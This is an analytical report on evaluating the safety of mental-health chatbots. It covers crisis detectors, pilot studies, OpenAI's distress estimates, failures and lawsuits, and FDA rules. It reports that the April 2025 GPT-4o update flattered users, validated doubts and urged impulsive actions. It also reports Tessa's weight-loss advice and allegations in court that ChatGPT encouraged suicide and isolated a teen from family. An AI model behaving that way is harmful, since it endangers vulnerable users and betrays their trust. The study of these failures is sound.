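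The sensitivity figure is less certain than the PPV. Crisis specialists labelled every flagged message. Staff reviewed the unflagged messages as part of their usual work, but specialists did not label them independently. The study counted a miss only if someone recognised a crisis and passed it on to the specialists, and treated all other unflagged messages as harmless. If one in 1,000 unflagged messages was a crisis, the system missed about 100 crises and its sensitivity was 84%. The paper also gives two counts of the crises that the word filter discarded, four in the text and 28 in a table. The higher count would put sensitivity at about 93%.

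Specialists could reduce this uncertainty by labeling a random sample of unflagged messages. If they read *n* messages and find no crises, the true rate of crises among unflagged messages is probably below 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Showing that the system catches at least 95% of crises would therefore require reading about 11,200 unflagged messages and finding none. A service could save effort by reading more of the messages that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely.

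The main result was that specialists triaged flagged messages in a median of about 10 minutes, compared with an average of more than 9 hours before the system. A few very long waits can raise an average sharply while barely changing the median. If 90 of 100 messages got an answer within half an hour and the other ten waited three and a half days, the average would be about 9 hours and the median no more than half an hour. The old figure also covered chat messages in general, while the new one covers only those the system flagged. And the new figure measures the time until a specialist marked the message as a real or false alarm, which may be well before anyone reached the patient. The delay probably fell a great deal, but the data can't show by how much, or whether fewer patients came to harm.

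Other changes can contribute to improvements seen after a system launches. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* describes an older system on a peer-support forum. The median wait for a reply to a crisis message fell from 2 hours 23 minutes to 47 minutes after launch, then to 29 minutes after moderators had training. The median wait for the least urgent messages also fell after launch, from 38 to 22 minutes. Putting crises first would not explain that, so moderators may also have been working faster or in greater numbers.

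Newer alerts also go to people other than clinical staff. ChatGPT has safeguards meant to warn parents when a teenager may be suicidal, but they failed to do so, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). For a system like this, the share of alerts that reach someone who can act matters as much as the detector's accuracy.

### A pilot of a consumer chatbot

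Slingshot AI trained its chatbot, Ash, specifically for mental health and offers it directly to the public. In *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Americans who came to Ash through advertisements on Meta's platforms, with no control group. From 1,808 user records, the team analysed 305 people who scored at least 10 for depression or anxiety at the start and completed at least one later questionnaire. About a quarter were also in therapy, and more than a third took psychiatric medication.

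Ash users' average PHQ-9 scores fell from 15.5 to 10.8 after six weeks and 10.2 after ten, a 34% improvement. Hull and colleagues argue that this is more than placebo effects and natural recovery would produce, citing research in which control groups in therapy trials improved by an average of 16%. But the improvement looks less impressive next to that of the waitlist group in the Therabot trial, which improved by 4.2 points in eight weeks, about a point less than Ash users did in ten. The two samples may differ in many ways, so this doesn't show that Ash adds just one point.

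The study's minimum score tended to select people at a low point, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Requiring a second questionnaire also removed anyone who tried Ash once, disliked it and left. Some of the 1,503 excluded people were ineligible for other reasons, but those who left early may well have done worse than those who stayed. The paper calls part of its analysis "intent-to-treat", but that part covers only the 305 people who remained after these exclusions.

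Even within this favourable sample, a statistical analysis classed 48% as non-responders, whose symptoms hardly changed. Among the others, people who used Ash more tended to improve more. That could mean Ash helped them, or that they kept using it because they were feeling better.

The evidence on safety is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The study excluded people with psychosis, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts beyond a set level. Automated classifiers flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions for possible crisis content, and a clinician checked that each of these users had received details of crisis lines or emergency services. The team also checked a random sample of 1,200 sessions for missed crises and found none. By the 3/*n* rule, up to about 18 of the unflagged sessions could have contained one, so if all 76 flags were correct, the classifiers' sensitivity could be as low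 as 80%. Cerebral's study relied on routine reports of missed crises instead of a random sample.

### How many ChatGPT users are in danger

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often its users show signs of serious distress. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups can overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once.

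The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that, of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time, 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the same proportions of users still show these signs, the figures are now at least 1.5 million and 700,000.

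At this scale, rare failures also affect many people. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm in real use by 65%, but it doesn't give the starting rate. If 10% of such replies were unsatisfactory before the update, 3.5% would be after it. If 1.5 million people each received one such reply a week, more than 50,000 of those replies would still be unsatisfactory.

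OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed guides describing each kind of conversation and using automated systems to find matches in real traffic. It acknowledges that finding a useful share of rare conversations means accepting false alarms, and that its estimates could change materially as the methods improve. It has not published the detector's sensitivity or specificity.

Without those two numbers, nobody outside the company can work out the true rate. The share of users a detector flags is:

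flagged share = (sensitivity × true share) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Suppose the 0.15% is simply the share flagged, with no correction for errors. Very different numbers of people could lie behind it.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share | People among one billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.99% | 0.28% | 2.8 million |
| 80% | 99.99% | 0.175% | 1.75 million |
| 80% | 99.9% | 0.06% | 630,000 |
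| Any | 99.85% | 0% | None |

The last row is clearly unrealistic for ChatGPT's users, but it shows that false alarms alone could produce the whole 0.15%, even if the detector were right about 99.85% of the people who are not in danger. An independent audit would need clinicians to read samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. Even then, the result would cover only what people type, and some suicidal users never mention suicidal thoughts.

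The estimates also can't show whether ChatGPT makes people more or less suicidal, because with so many users, some would be in crisis whatever the chatbot did. The weekly figure is a poor guide to how many people are affected over a year, since the 0.15% could be largely the same people each week or mostly new ones. OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be comparable with these, so a future fall from 0.15% to 0.10% could reflect either a new detector or a change in users.

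### When the model changes under the same name

A model can change a lot without getting a new name, as GPT-5 did between August and October 2025. OpenAI used automated grading to score both versions on its own sets of difficult conversations.

| Share of replies that met OpenAI's standards | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
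| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI announced this change, and by its own measure it was a large improvement. But a clinic that had tested the August version would have had results for a model its patients no longer used. A later update could also make replies worse, and the provider may not notice or announce it. OpenAI also sends some sensitive conversations to a different model from the one the user chose, so testing only the chosen model may miss the replies that matter most.

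Some developers offer *dated snapshots*, which are model versions that stay fixed under a name that includes a date. Only five of the 41 models in the audit by Flathers and colleagues had one. For the rest, the team recorded the model name returned with each answer. This helps, but a general name can stay the same when the model changes.

A model's replies may change even when a service uses a fixed snapshot of it. Flathers and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's recommendations for treating depression changed even though its parameters and the prompt stayed the same. A service therefore needs to keep testing the replies.

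### What monitoring would need

Monitoring starts with a fixed version of the whole system, including the model, its instructions, its safety filters and any rules for passing a conversation to another model. The service should log which version produced each reply and keep the previous version available so it can go back if an update causes problems.

The service also needs a private set of test conversations to run before every update and at regular intervals between updates. With 500 conversations and a usual pass rate of 95%, chance alone would move the result by up to about 2 points either way, so a drop to 94% could easily be chance, but a drop to 90% would call for an investigation. The scoring method also has to stay fixed, because a new LLM judge can change the results even if the replies are the same.

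Test conversations can't cover everything patients write, so clinicians should also read a sample of real ones, including some the system did not flag, with patients' consent and their privacy protected. If one conversation in 500 contains a dangerous reply, reading 1,500 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Large consumer services may struggle to do this promptly. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to review.

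The service then has to link its records to what happens to patients. NHS Talking Therapies already collects symptom scores throughout treatment, which makes this easier. Cerebral could check whether patients went to hospital after it flagged their messages, which Swaminathan and colleagues suggest as future work. A consumer app usually knows only what its users report, and it learns least about those who stop using it. It would need permission to contact them again or to consult their health records.

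Patients, relatives and staff also need a simple way to report harm, and someone outside the product team should investigate those reports. Reports are hard to compare unless services agree on what to count. In *A Paradigm Shift in Progress*, Torous and Cipriani consider defining harm and adverse events the most pressing task in evaluating these tools, and argue that companies must share standard measures and outcome data to earn trust. Services should also publish how many users they have, because ten reports from 1,000 people are far more worrying than ten from a million.

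Finally, the service should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the model, and the rule has to allow for chance. Cerebral had about 17 recorded crises a day, so missing two of them would put that day's sensitivity at 88%. A model that catches 97% of crises overall would miss two or more on roughly three days a month, so withdrawing it whenever daily sensitivity fell below 90% would often shut it down needlessly. Its monthly sensitivity would fall below 95% less than 1% of the time. A month is too long to wait after a death or a reply that encourages self-harm, so a single event of either kind should trigger an immediate review and, if necessary, suspension.

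Withdrawing a model also carries risks. If Cerebral switched off its detector, crisis messages would go back into the ordinary queue, and Cerebral would need extra staff to read them. Torous and Cipriani also note concern that people attached to a chatbot may suffer when it changes or disappears. A service that offers a chatbot for emotional support should be ready to tell users what is happening and put them in touch with a person.

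## Failures of deployed health chatbots

Some health chatbots have failed after being released to the public without real testing. The evidence for these failures varies a lot. Operators acknowledged two of them, and families and state governments allege others in lawsuits. Researchers found the rest by asking chatbots test questions, without involving patients.

### Tessa

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered the public a chatbot called Tessa. According to WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023), Tessa was built to deliver Body Positive, a CBT-based program to prevent eating disorders, not treat them. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist who helped lead the team that built Tessa, told NPR that the team wrote every reply in advance because AI wasn't ready for this population. Michigan Public (2023) reported that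 this rule-based version was the one the team tested and studied.

In 2022, as part of a "systems upgrade", Cass, the company that ran Tessa's software, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could now write replies that nobody had checked. In spring 2023, an eating-disorder activist reported on Instagram that Tessa had given her weight-loss advice. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) lists Tessa's recommendations to lose weight, count calories and measure body fat. NEDA dismissed the complaint, then deleted its statement when evidence supported the activist, and took Tessa down.

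The two organisations disagree about who knew of the change. NEDA's chief executive said Cass had altered Tessa without NEDA's knowledge or approval (WYSU, 2023). Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. Both could be right, since a contract can allow an upgrade that nobody at the charity notices. Outsiders were no better informed, and WIRED's report on the suspension still described Tessa as a chatbot built without generative AI.

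Rauws also defended the new feature in a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. He said it drew only on authoritative sources, attached disclaimers to its answers and performed well in most cases. The weight-loss advice came with a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider. His defence does not address the main problem, that ordinary weight-loss advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Tessa's answers might well have passed a general medical benchmark.

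According to another report in the AI Incident Database, 5,200 people had used Tessa without complaining to NEDA before the problem surfaced. This is weak evidence of safety. If everyone who got harmful advice would have complained, the 3/*n* rule would put the rate of harmful advice below about 1 in 1,700. If only one in 50 would have complained, the rate could be as high as 3%, or about 150 people. Some of the 5,200 may also have used Tessa before the change.

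A fairly small test could have caught the failure. Cass or NEDA could have asked people who had recovered from eating disorders to help write 100 questions about food and weight, then put them to the new version before release. If that version gave harmful advice in 5% of such conversations, the test would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one case. But NEDA could have insisted on this test only if it had known about the change.

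### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then talked to. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company named mental health and emotional over-reliance among its safety concerns.

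The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks, including automated evaluations and a small trial with some users. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial liked it. None of the launch checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI also thinks a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

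Within days of an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, users widely reported excessive flattery and support for delusions and destructive ideas (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April and later said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a launch. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's explanation to a good outage report and noted that the model had received five major updates in ChatGPT since its release, all under the same name.

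Nobody has measured how many people the update harmed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At the rate OpenAI estimated six months later, about 750,000 of them would have shown signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and some of them presumably used the new version during those three days.

The trial measured whether users liked the replies, which is a poor measure when a user is wrong about something important. Someone who believes that their neighbours are spying on them may well prefer a chatbot that agrees. OpenAI could have compared the old and new versions on conversations where the chatbot should disagree with the user, such as when a user says they have stopped their medication because they feel cured. This comparison would have needed no patients and would probably have shown a large difference, since users quickly noticed one.

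### Deaths and delusions alleged in court

The best-known suit against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, who sued that August, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, discouraged him from confiding in his family, and kept talking to him although OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies causing his death. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards.

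Many more suits have followed:

- In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide (Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* covers the filing).
- A man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental-health problems, and that the advice led to a crisis, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.
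- In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits. One is over the death of a 15-year-old.
- Later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death. Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, describes the family's allegations. They argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports.

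Eight state attorneys general also filed suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026) analyse in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they shouldn't be counted as eight independent investigations.

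These cases are mostly at an early stage. A federal judge sent Florida's similar suit back to state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). The ruling decided only which court should hear the case. In a different kind of case, over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It may argue along similar lines in other cases.

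Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, has faced similar suits. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide, alleging that he had become dependent on one of its characters and that the service did not adequately protect children. The company contested the suit and defended its safety measures, and in late 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, without a court deciding whether the allegations were true.

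Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. By early December, a buyer had won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says the service will continue but that the accounts of users under 18 will not be transferred.

Neither product had to pass a clinical trial before release. If the allegations are right, two other tests were also missing, and the first is of very long conversations. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. Benchmarks with simulated patients often stop after 10 or 20 turns, while people in the Therabot trial sent an average of 260 messages each.

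Longer conversations are more likely to include a dangerous reply, even if the chatbot doesn't get worse as it goes on. If each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is 2% over 20 replies and 86% over 2,000.

The second is a test of what happens after software detects danger. If the Raines' account of hundreds of flagged messages is accurate, the software detected the danger but the response failed. Testers could pose as users in crisis on the live service and record whether a human steps in, and how soon.

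### ChatGPT Health and urgent cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. The first independent safety evaluation appeared in *Nature Medicine* the next month. Researchers at Mount Sinai wrote 60 scenarios and varied details such as the patient's race, access to care and whether somebody played down the symptoms (Mount Sinai, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, 2026). They ran each scenario 16 times, for a total of 960 runs, and compared the advice with the judgement of three doctors.

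ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as strokes correctly, but it under-triaged 52% of the cases that doctors said needed emergency care. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), it also told 64% of the patients who only needed to rest at home to do more, such as book an appointment.

OpenAI's spokesperson called the study "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in real situations. The company also argued that the product was built for multi-turn conversations and had only a limited number of users at the time, Medical Economics reported. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the released data and repeated part of the test on other models. Their findings, in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, give some support to the first objection.

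The 52% figure rests on four scenarios covering two diagnoses: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), each presented with and without measurements such as test results. It therefore excludes the strokes and severe allergic reactions that ChatGPT Health handled well. The chatbot answered each scenario 16 times, and 33 of the 64 answers were too low in urgency. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33, so ChatGPT Health under-triaged 88% of the asthma runs and 16% of the diabetes runs. A doctor who checked the scenarios for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department.

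In the original test, the chatbot also had to choose one of four letters and was not allowed to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four cases to six leading models in different formats.

| Format of the question and answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Original wording, answer in free text | 35% |
| Patient's wording, answer in free text | 50% |
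| Patient's wording, answer as a letter | 21% |

All of the low-scoring free-text answers to the patient's wording advised the patient to be seen within a day or two. Usually the model said to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or the symptoms returned. This advice was scored as a miss, but whether it was one depends on the patient's next message, which the test did not allow.

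This does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product itself because it wasn't available in their region. Each format also produced new answers, so some of the differences may be real changes in the advice. But the 52% should not be quoted as the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses. A better test would script the patient's answers, let the chatbot ask its questions, and score its final advice.

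ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with the number of the 988 crisis line when a user is at high risk of suicide. The Mount Sinai team found that the banner appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described a specific plan. This is a serious fault and the more worrying result for mental health. Only six of the 60 scenarios concerned mental health, so the finding needs repeating with many more cases, but the reanalysis gives no reason to doubt it.

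*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were also good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. Newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis, according to Transluce, an AI research organisation, but they still sometimes struggle when suicide comes up in role-play or creative writing.

In July 2026, OpenAI announced a dedicated space in ChatGPT where users can share their medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). Records could supply facts that users forget to mention, but the earlier tests of ChatGPT Health did not cover this version.

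### 888 answers rated by doctors

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published test of chatbots on everyday medical questions. The researchers put 222 questions, such as how to treat a baby's fever, to the public versions of four chatbots. Doctors judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They rated an answer "problematic" if it fell below what a specialist would have written, and "unsafe" if acting on it could harm someone.

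The doctors found 31% of the answers problematic, from 22% for Claude to 43% for Llama. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o. The most common fault was failing to ask for information that the answer depended on. Several chatbots suggested giving water to a child without asking the child's age, although water can be fatal for young infants. When a parent asked what to do about a suicidal child, Llama gave the standard advice to ask the child directly about suicide, but didn't recommend emergency care if the child said yes.

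All four chatbots gave problematic answers to the same nine questions, so asking a second chatbot would not have been a reliable safeguard. Unrelated failures would have produced fewer than two such questions on average. Part of the overlap may come from the doctors, because the same doctor judged all four answers to a question and some doctors were probably stricter than others.

Only one doctor judged each answer, which is a weakness given how much the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed about harm. Draelos and colleagues estimate that a 5% rate of unsafe answers would mean more than 2 million a month in the United States. That estimate is too uncertain to rely on, because they chose questions that ask for advice and left out safer ones, such as whether an illness is contagious. They had no doctors answer the same questions for comparison, and they collected the answers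 in late 2024 from models that companies have since replaced.

A smaller audit in *BMJ Open* had similar results. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that researchers asked five chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance in February 2025. Half the answers were inaccurate or incomplete, and 19.6% were "highly problematic", according to HealthDay (2026). The team chose topics that attract misinformation, so the rate of poor answers is probably lower for ordinary questions.

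### What the research on harm adds

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 articles about harm. Its list of 22 types of harm and risk comes from 32 of these articles, which discuss the subject without presenting new data. The list includes suicide, psychosis, poor data security and the sudden loss of a chatbot when its servers shut down. Data security came up most often, in 13 articles, while nine discussed severe cases such as suicide. These counts reflect what authors worry about, not how common each harm is.

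Diel and colleagues conclude that it is unknown how often most of these harms occur and how they affect users. Of the 29 studies of chatbots used for mental health support, 18 tested replies to invented cases and only two examined conversations between patients and chatbots. Six of the seven articles on "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot is thought to trigger or reinforce delusions, were theoretical. The best-supported harm was worse performance on mental tasks after people had relied on a chatbot for them.

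The review deliberately left out research on benefits, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. It also did not assess the quality of the studies, and agreement on which articles to include was only moderate (a kappa of 0.44).

### What a case can prove

A case report or a well-documented lawsuit can show that a particular failure is possible. One transcript in which a chatbot encourages a delusion is enough to refute a claim that its safeguards always prevent this. A transcript can also help with designing tests by showing how the failure developed, such as whether the chatbot agreed at once or only after weeks of pressure. However, a legal complaint usually quotes the passages that help the plaintiff.

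Reported cases can't show how often a failure happens, because uneventful conversations rarely get reported. They also miss some of the worst outcomes. Draelos and colleagues point out that people may never look through the victim's chat history after a catastrophe.

It is even harder to know whether the person would otherwise have been safe. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a 2026 review, gathers reports of psychiatric symptoms "temporally associated" with chatbot use, which means only that the two occurred around the same time. Suicide kills about 9 in 100,000 people worldwide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of ChatGPT's billion weekly users would die by suicide every year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and many would have recent conversations with it on their phones. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 900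 deaths a year, and no collection of individual cases could show which.

Illness can also lead people to chatbots. Diel and colleagues describe a study of 3,843 adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. In a randomised trial with 981 people, the assigned type of chatbot use had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Neither study was about suicide, and a chatbot could still make things worse for someone who was already ill when they started using it.

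### People who say a chatbot helped

Some users credit a chatbot with saving their lives. Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika and reported in 2024 that 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Draelos and colleagues mention a man who went to an emergency department on ChatGPT's advice and turned out to have a dangerous breakdown of muscle tissue. These accounts have the same limits as the reports of harm, and the survey missed people who had stopped using Replika.

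Both kinds of account can be true of the same product. Suppose 1,000 suicidal people use a chatbot, and it prevents 30 of them from attempting suicide but leads 10 others to attempt it. There are 20 fewer attempts overall, yet ten families have a justified complaint. If the numbers were reversed, the news stories could look much the same. Only a comparison with similar people who did not use the chatbot could distinguish the two situations.

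Having no care is also dangerous, though the harm rarely leads to a lawsuit or a news story. NEDA was closing its staffed helpline around the time it withdrew Tessa, so people who would have contacted either one lost both. A chatbot that ends the conversation whenever someone mentions suicide would avoid some of the failures alleged in court, but it might abandon a person who has told nobody else. These risks don't excuse failures like Tessa's, because the new feature could have been tested while the old, scripted version stayed available.

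The table matches each failure to the tests that were missing or, for the lawsuits, would have been relevant if the allegations are true.

| Failure | Strength of the evidence | Missing test | What the test would involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa's weight-loss advice | NEDA withdrew the chatbot | Changed components, vulnerable users | Put questions written with former patients to every new version before release |
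| GPT-4o's excessive agreement | OpenAI acknowledged it | Changed components, vulnerable users | Compare old and new versions where a good reply has to disagree |
| Deaths and delusions in the lawsuits | Allegations, which OpenAI disputes; some Character.AI suits settled | Long conversations, vulnerable users, escalation to a human | Continue test conversations for hundreds of turns, and time how long a person takes to respond to a flag |
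| ChatGPT Health's advice on urgency | One study, with a disputed error rate | Conversations with follow-up questions | Script the patient's answers and score the final advice |
| ChatGPT Health's crisis banner | One study with few relevant scenarios | Escalation to a human | Check that referrals to a crisis line become more likely as risk rises |
| Unsafe answers found by Draelos and colleagues | One doctor's judgement of each answer | Vulnerable users | Leave out a vital fact, such as a baby's age, and check that the chatbot asks for it |

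## What regulators, reporting guidelines and professional bodies ask for

A company generally has to prove its chatbot is safe and effective before release only if it counts as a medical device. Most other demands on mental-health models, including those from researchers and professional bodies, are advisory.

### Wellness product or medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The legal definition covers products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. According to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), a company's statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it can all be evidence of that intention. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease falls outside the definition.

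In January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2019 guidance on low-risk wellness products with *General Wellness* (2026), which is not legally binding. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) and Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* give examples of product claims that do and do not fall under the guidance. The third row below comes from the agency's executive summary.

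| What the company says the product does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Helps people relax or manage stress | Wellness product, no review |
| Helps people live well with anxiety | Can be a wellness product if it is low risk and promises no measurable clinical outcome |
| Gives psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day" | May be a device, but the FDA does not enforce the requirements |
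| Helps treat an anxiety disorder | Device, subject to regulation |

The same model could give the same reply to the same anxious person under all four descriptions.

A device's route to market depends on its risk and on whether a similar device is already on sale. A company can get a low- or moderate-risk device cleared through the 510(k) process by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. A new type of device at that level of risk goes through the De Novo process, and a high-risk device needs premarket approval.

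The FDA looks for well-controlled clinical trials of the digital mental-health devices it reviews. Many people in psychiatric trials improve on a placebo, so these trials usually compare the device with a sham or active control that matches it in everything except the therapeutic element. The Therabot and Kai trials used waitlists, which would not qualify as this kind of control. But a convincing sham chatbot is hard to design, because a friendly conversation without therapy techniques may also help. The trial that compared ChatMind with ChatGPT came close to using a matched control.

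No company has yet taken a generative mental-health product through this process. In November 2025, the director of the FDA's device centre said that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices but no generative AI for a mental-health condition. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a tracker on an app maker's website, counted 1,614 authorisations on the agency's list of 4 September 2026, and still found no generative AI for mental health. The list does include six AI aids for diagnosing autism, as Moen (2026) points out in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, so the agency's executive summary was too broad in stating that none of its AI devices was for any mental-health use.

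### What the FDA's advisers recommended

On 6 November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI for mental health. The committee's advice does not bind the FDA. The FDA asked it to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. Patients would use it at home on their own.

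FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee wanted trials to use stronger comparisons than waitlists and as few exclusions as possible (*Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025). It also wanted them to measure daily functioning and how often the chatbot misses a safety problem, in addition to PHQ-9 scores. Testing would begin under clinicians' supervision and proceed in stages. Starting with supervision makes it easier to include high-risk patients, since a clinician would be monitoring the first ones.

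FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes how to prepare for crises before a patient uses the app. A health professional would do a full evaluation, looking for physical causes and substance use, and the patient would agree to a plan in case symptoms get worse. The app could have a button that connects the user to further help with one tap. The label should make clear that the user is talking to an AI and include crisis information and a warning about overuse.

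The committee wanted companies to monitor their products after release for declining performance, excessive use and shifts to purposes the agency had not reviewed. It also wanted patients and clinicians to have a clear way to report harm, and suggested sending prescribers information about their patients' use.

The committee then considered three versions sold without a prescription, and saw more risk in each than in the last. The first was for people already diagnosed with depression, and the committee would consider it only for mild illness. The company would need a reliable way to confirm the diagnosis and evidence as strong as that required for supervised use. The second would diagnose and treat depression without a clinician, which requires ruling out other illnesses and detecting suicidal thoughts. The committee judged current AI unable to do this reliably. The third would diagnose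 and treat several conditions involving sadness, also without a clinician.

For patients aged 21 or under, the committee asked for large, well-controlled trials run with child specialists, and for designs suited to each stage of development. It also recommended limits on use and continuous oversight by clinicians. Members were strongly uncomfortable with any version for this age group that worked without a prescription or a clinician. They also worried that poorer children would get chatbots instead of therapists.

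The published summaries of the meeting give no minimum benefit, length of follow-up or acceptable rate of missed crises. The acceptable miss rate, for example, would strongly affect how large a trial must be. By the 3/*n* rule, a company would have to observe 60 crises without a miss to show that its chatbot misses fewer than 5% of them. If crises were as common as safety contacts in the Therabot trial (15 among 106 users), the company would need about 420 chatbot users, four times as many as in that trial.

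### Slingshot AI and Public Citizen

At the meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, argued against strict new rules for wellness chatbots. He said that people with unmet needs were already turning to generative AI, that a well-designed model could help them at low risk, and that existing policy covered the main dangers. When a committee member asked how Slingshot separates wellness from medicine, Hull cited repeated notices that Ash cannot diagnose and must be paired with professional care.

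Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted rigorous clinical trials for any AI therapy tool. He said the FDA had cleared digital devices on limited evidence before, and that autonomous tools should not be used with children until trials had shown them to be safe and effective in adults. He also warned that a company might use FDA authorisation as a defence when injured users sought compensation.

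Hull's case is reasonable for a product that helps people with ordinary stress, since requiring a large trial for every such app would keep many harmless ones off the market, but it fits Ash less well. For their own study, Hull and colleagues selected people with at least moderate symptoms, most of whom were not in therapy despite the notices, and claimed in the title that generative AI "reduces depression". This shows that a wellness app can attract people who are ill, though it does not settle Ash's legal status, because a research paper is not an advertisement. At the meeting, Diana Zuckerman, who leads another health advocacy group, similarly called the distinction flawed because users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

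### Changes after authorisation

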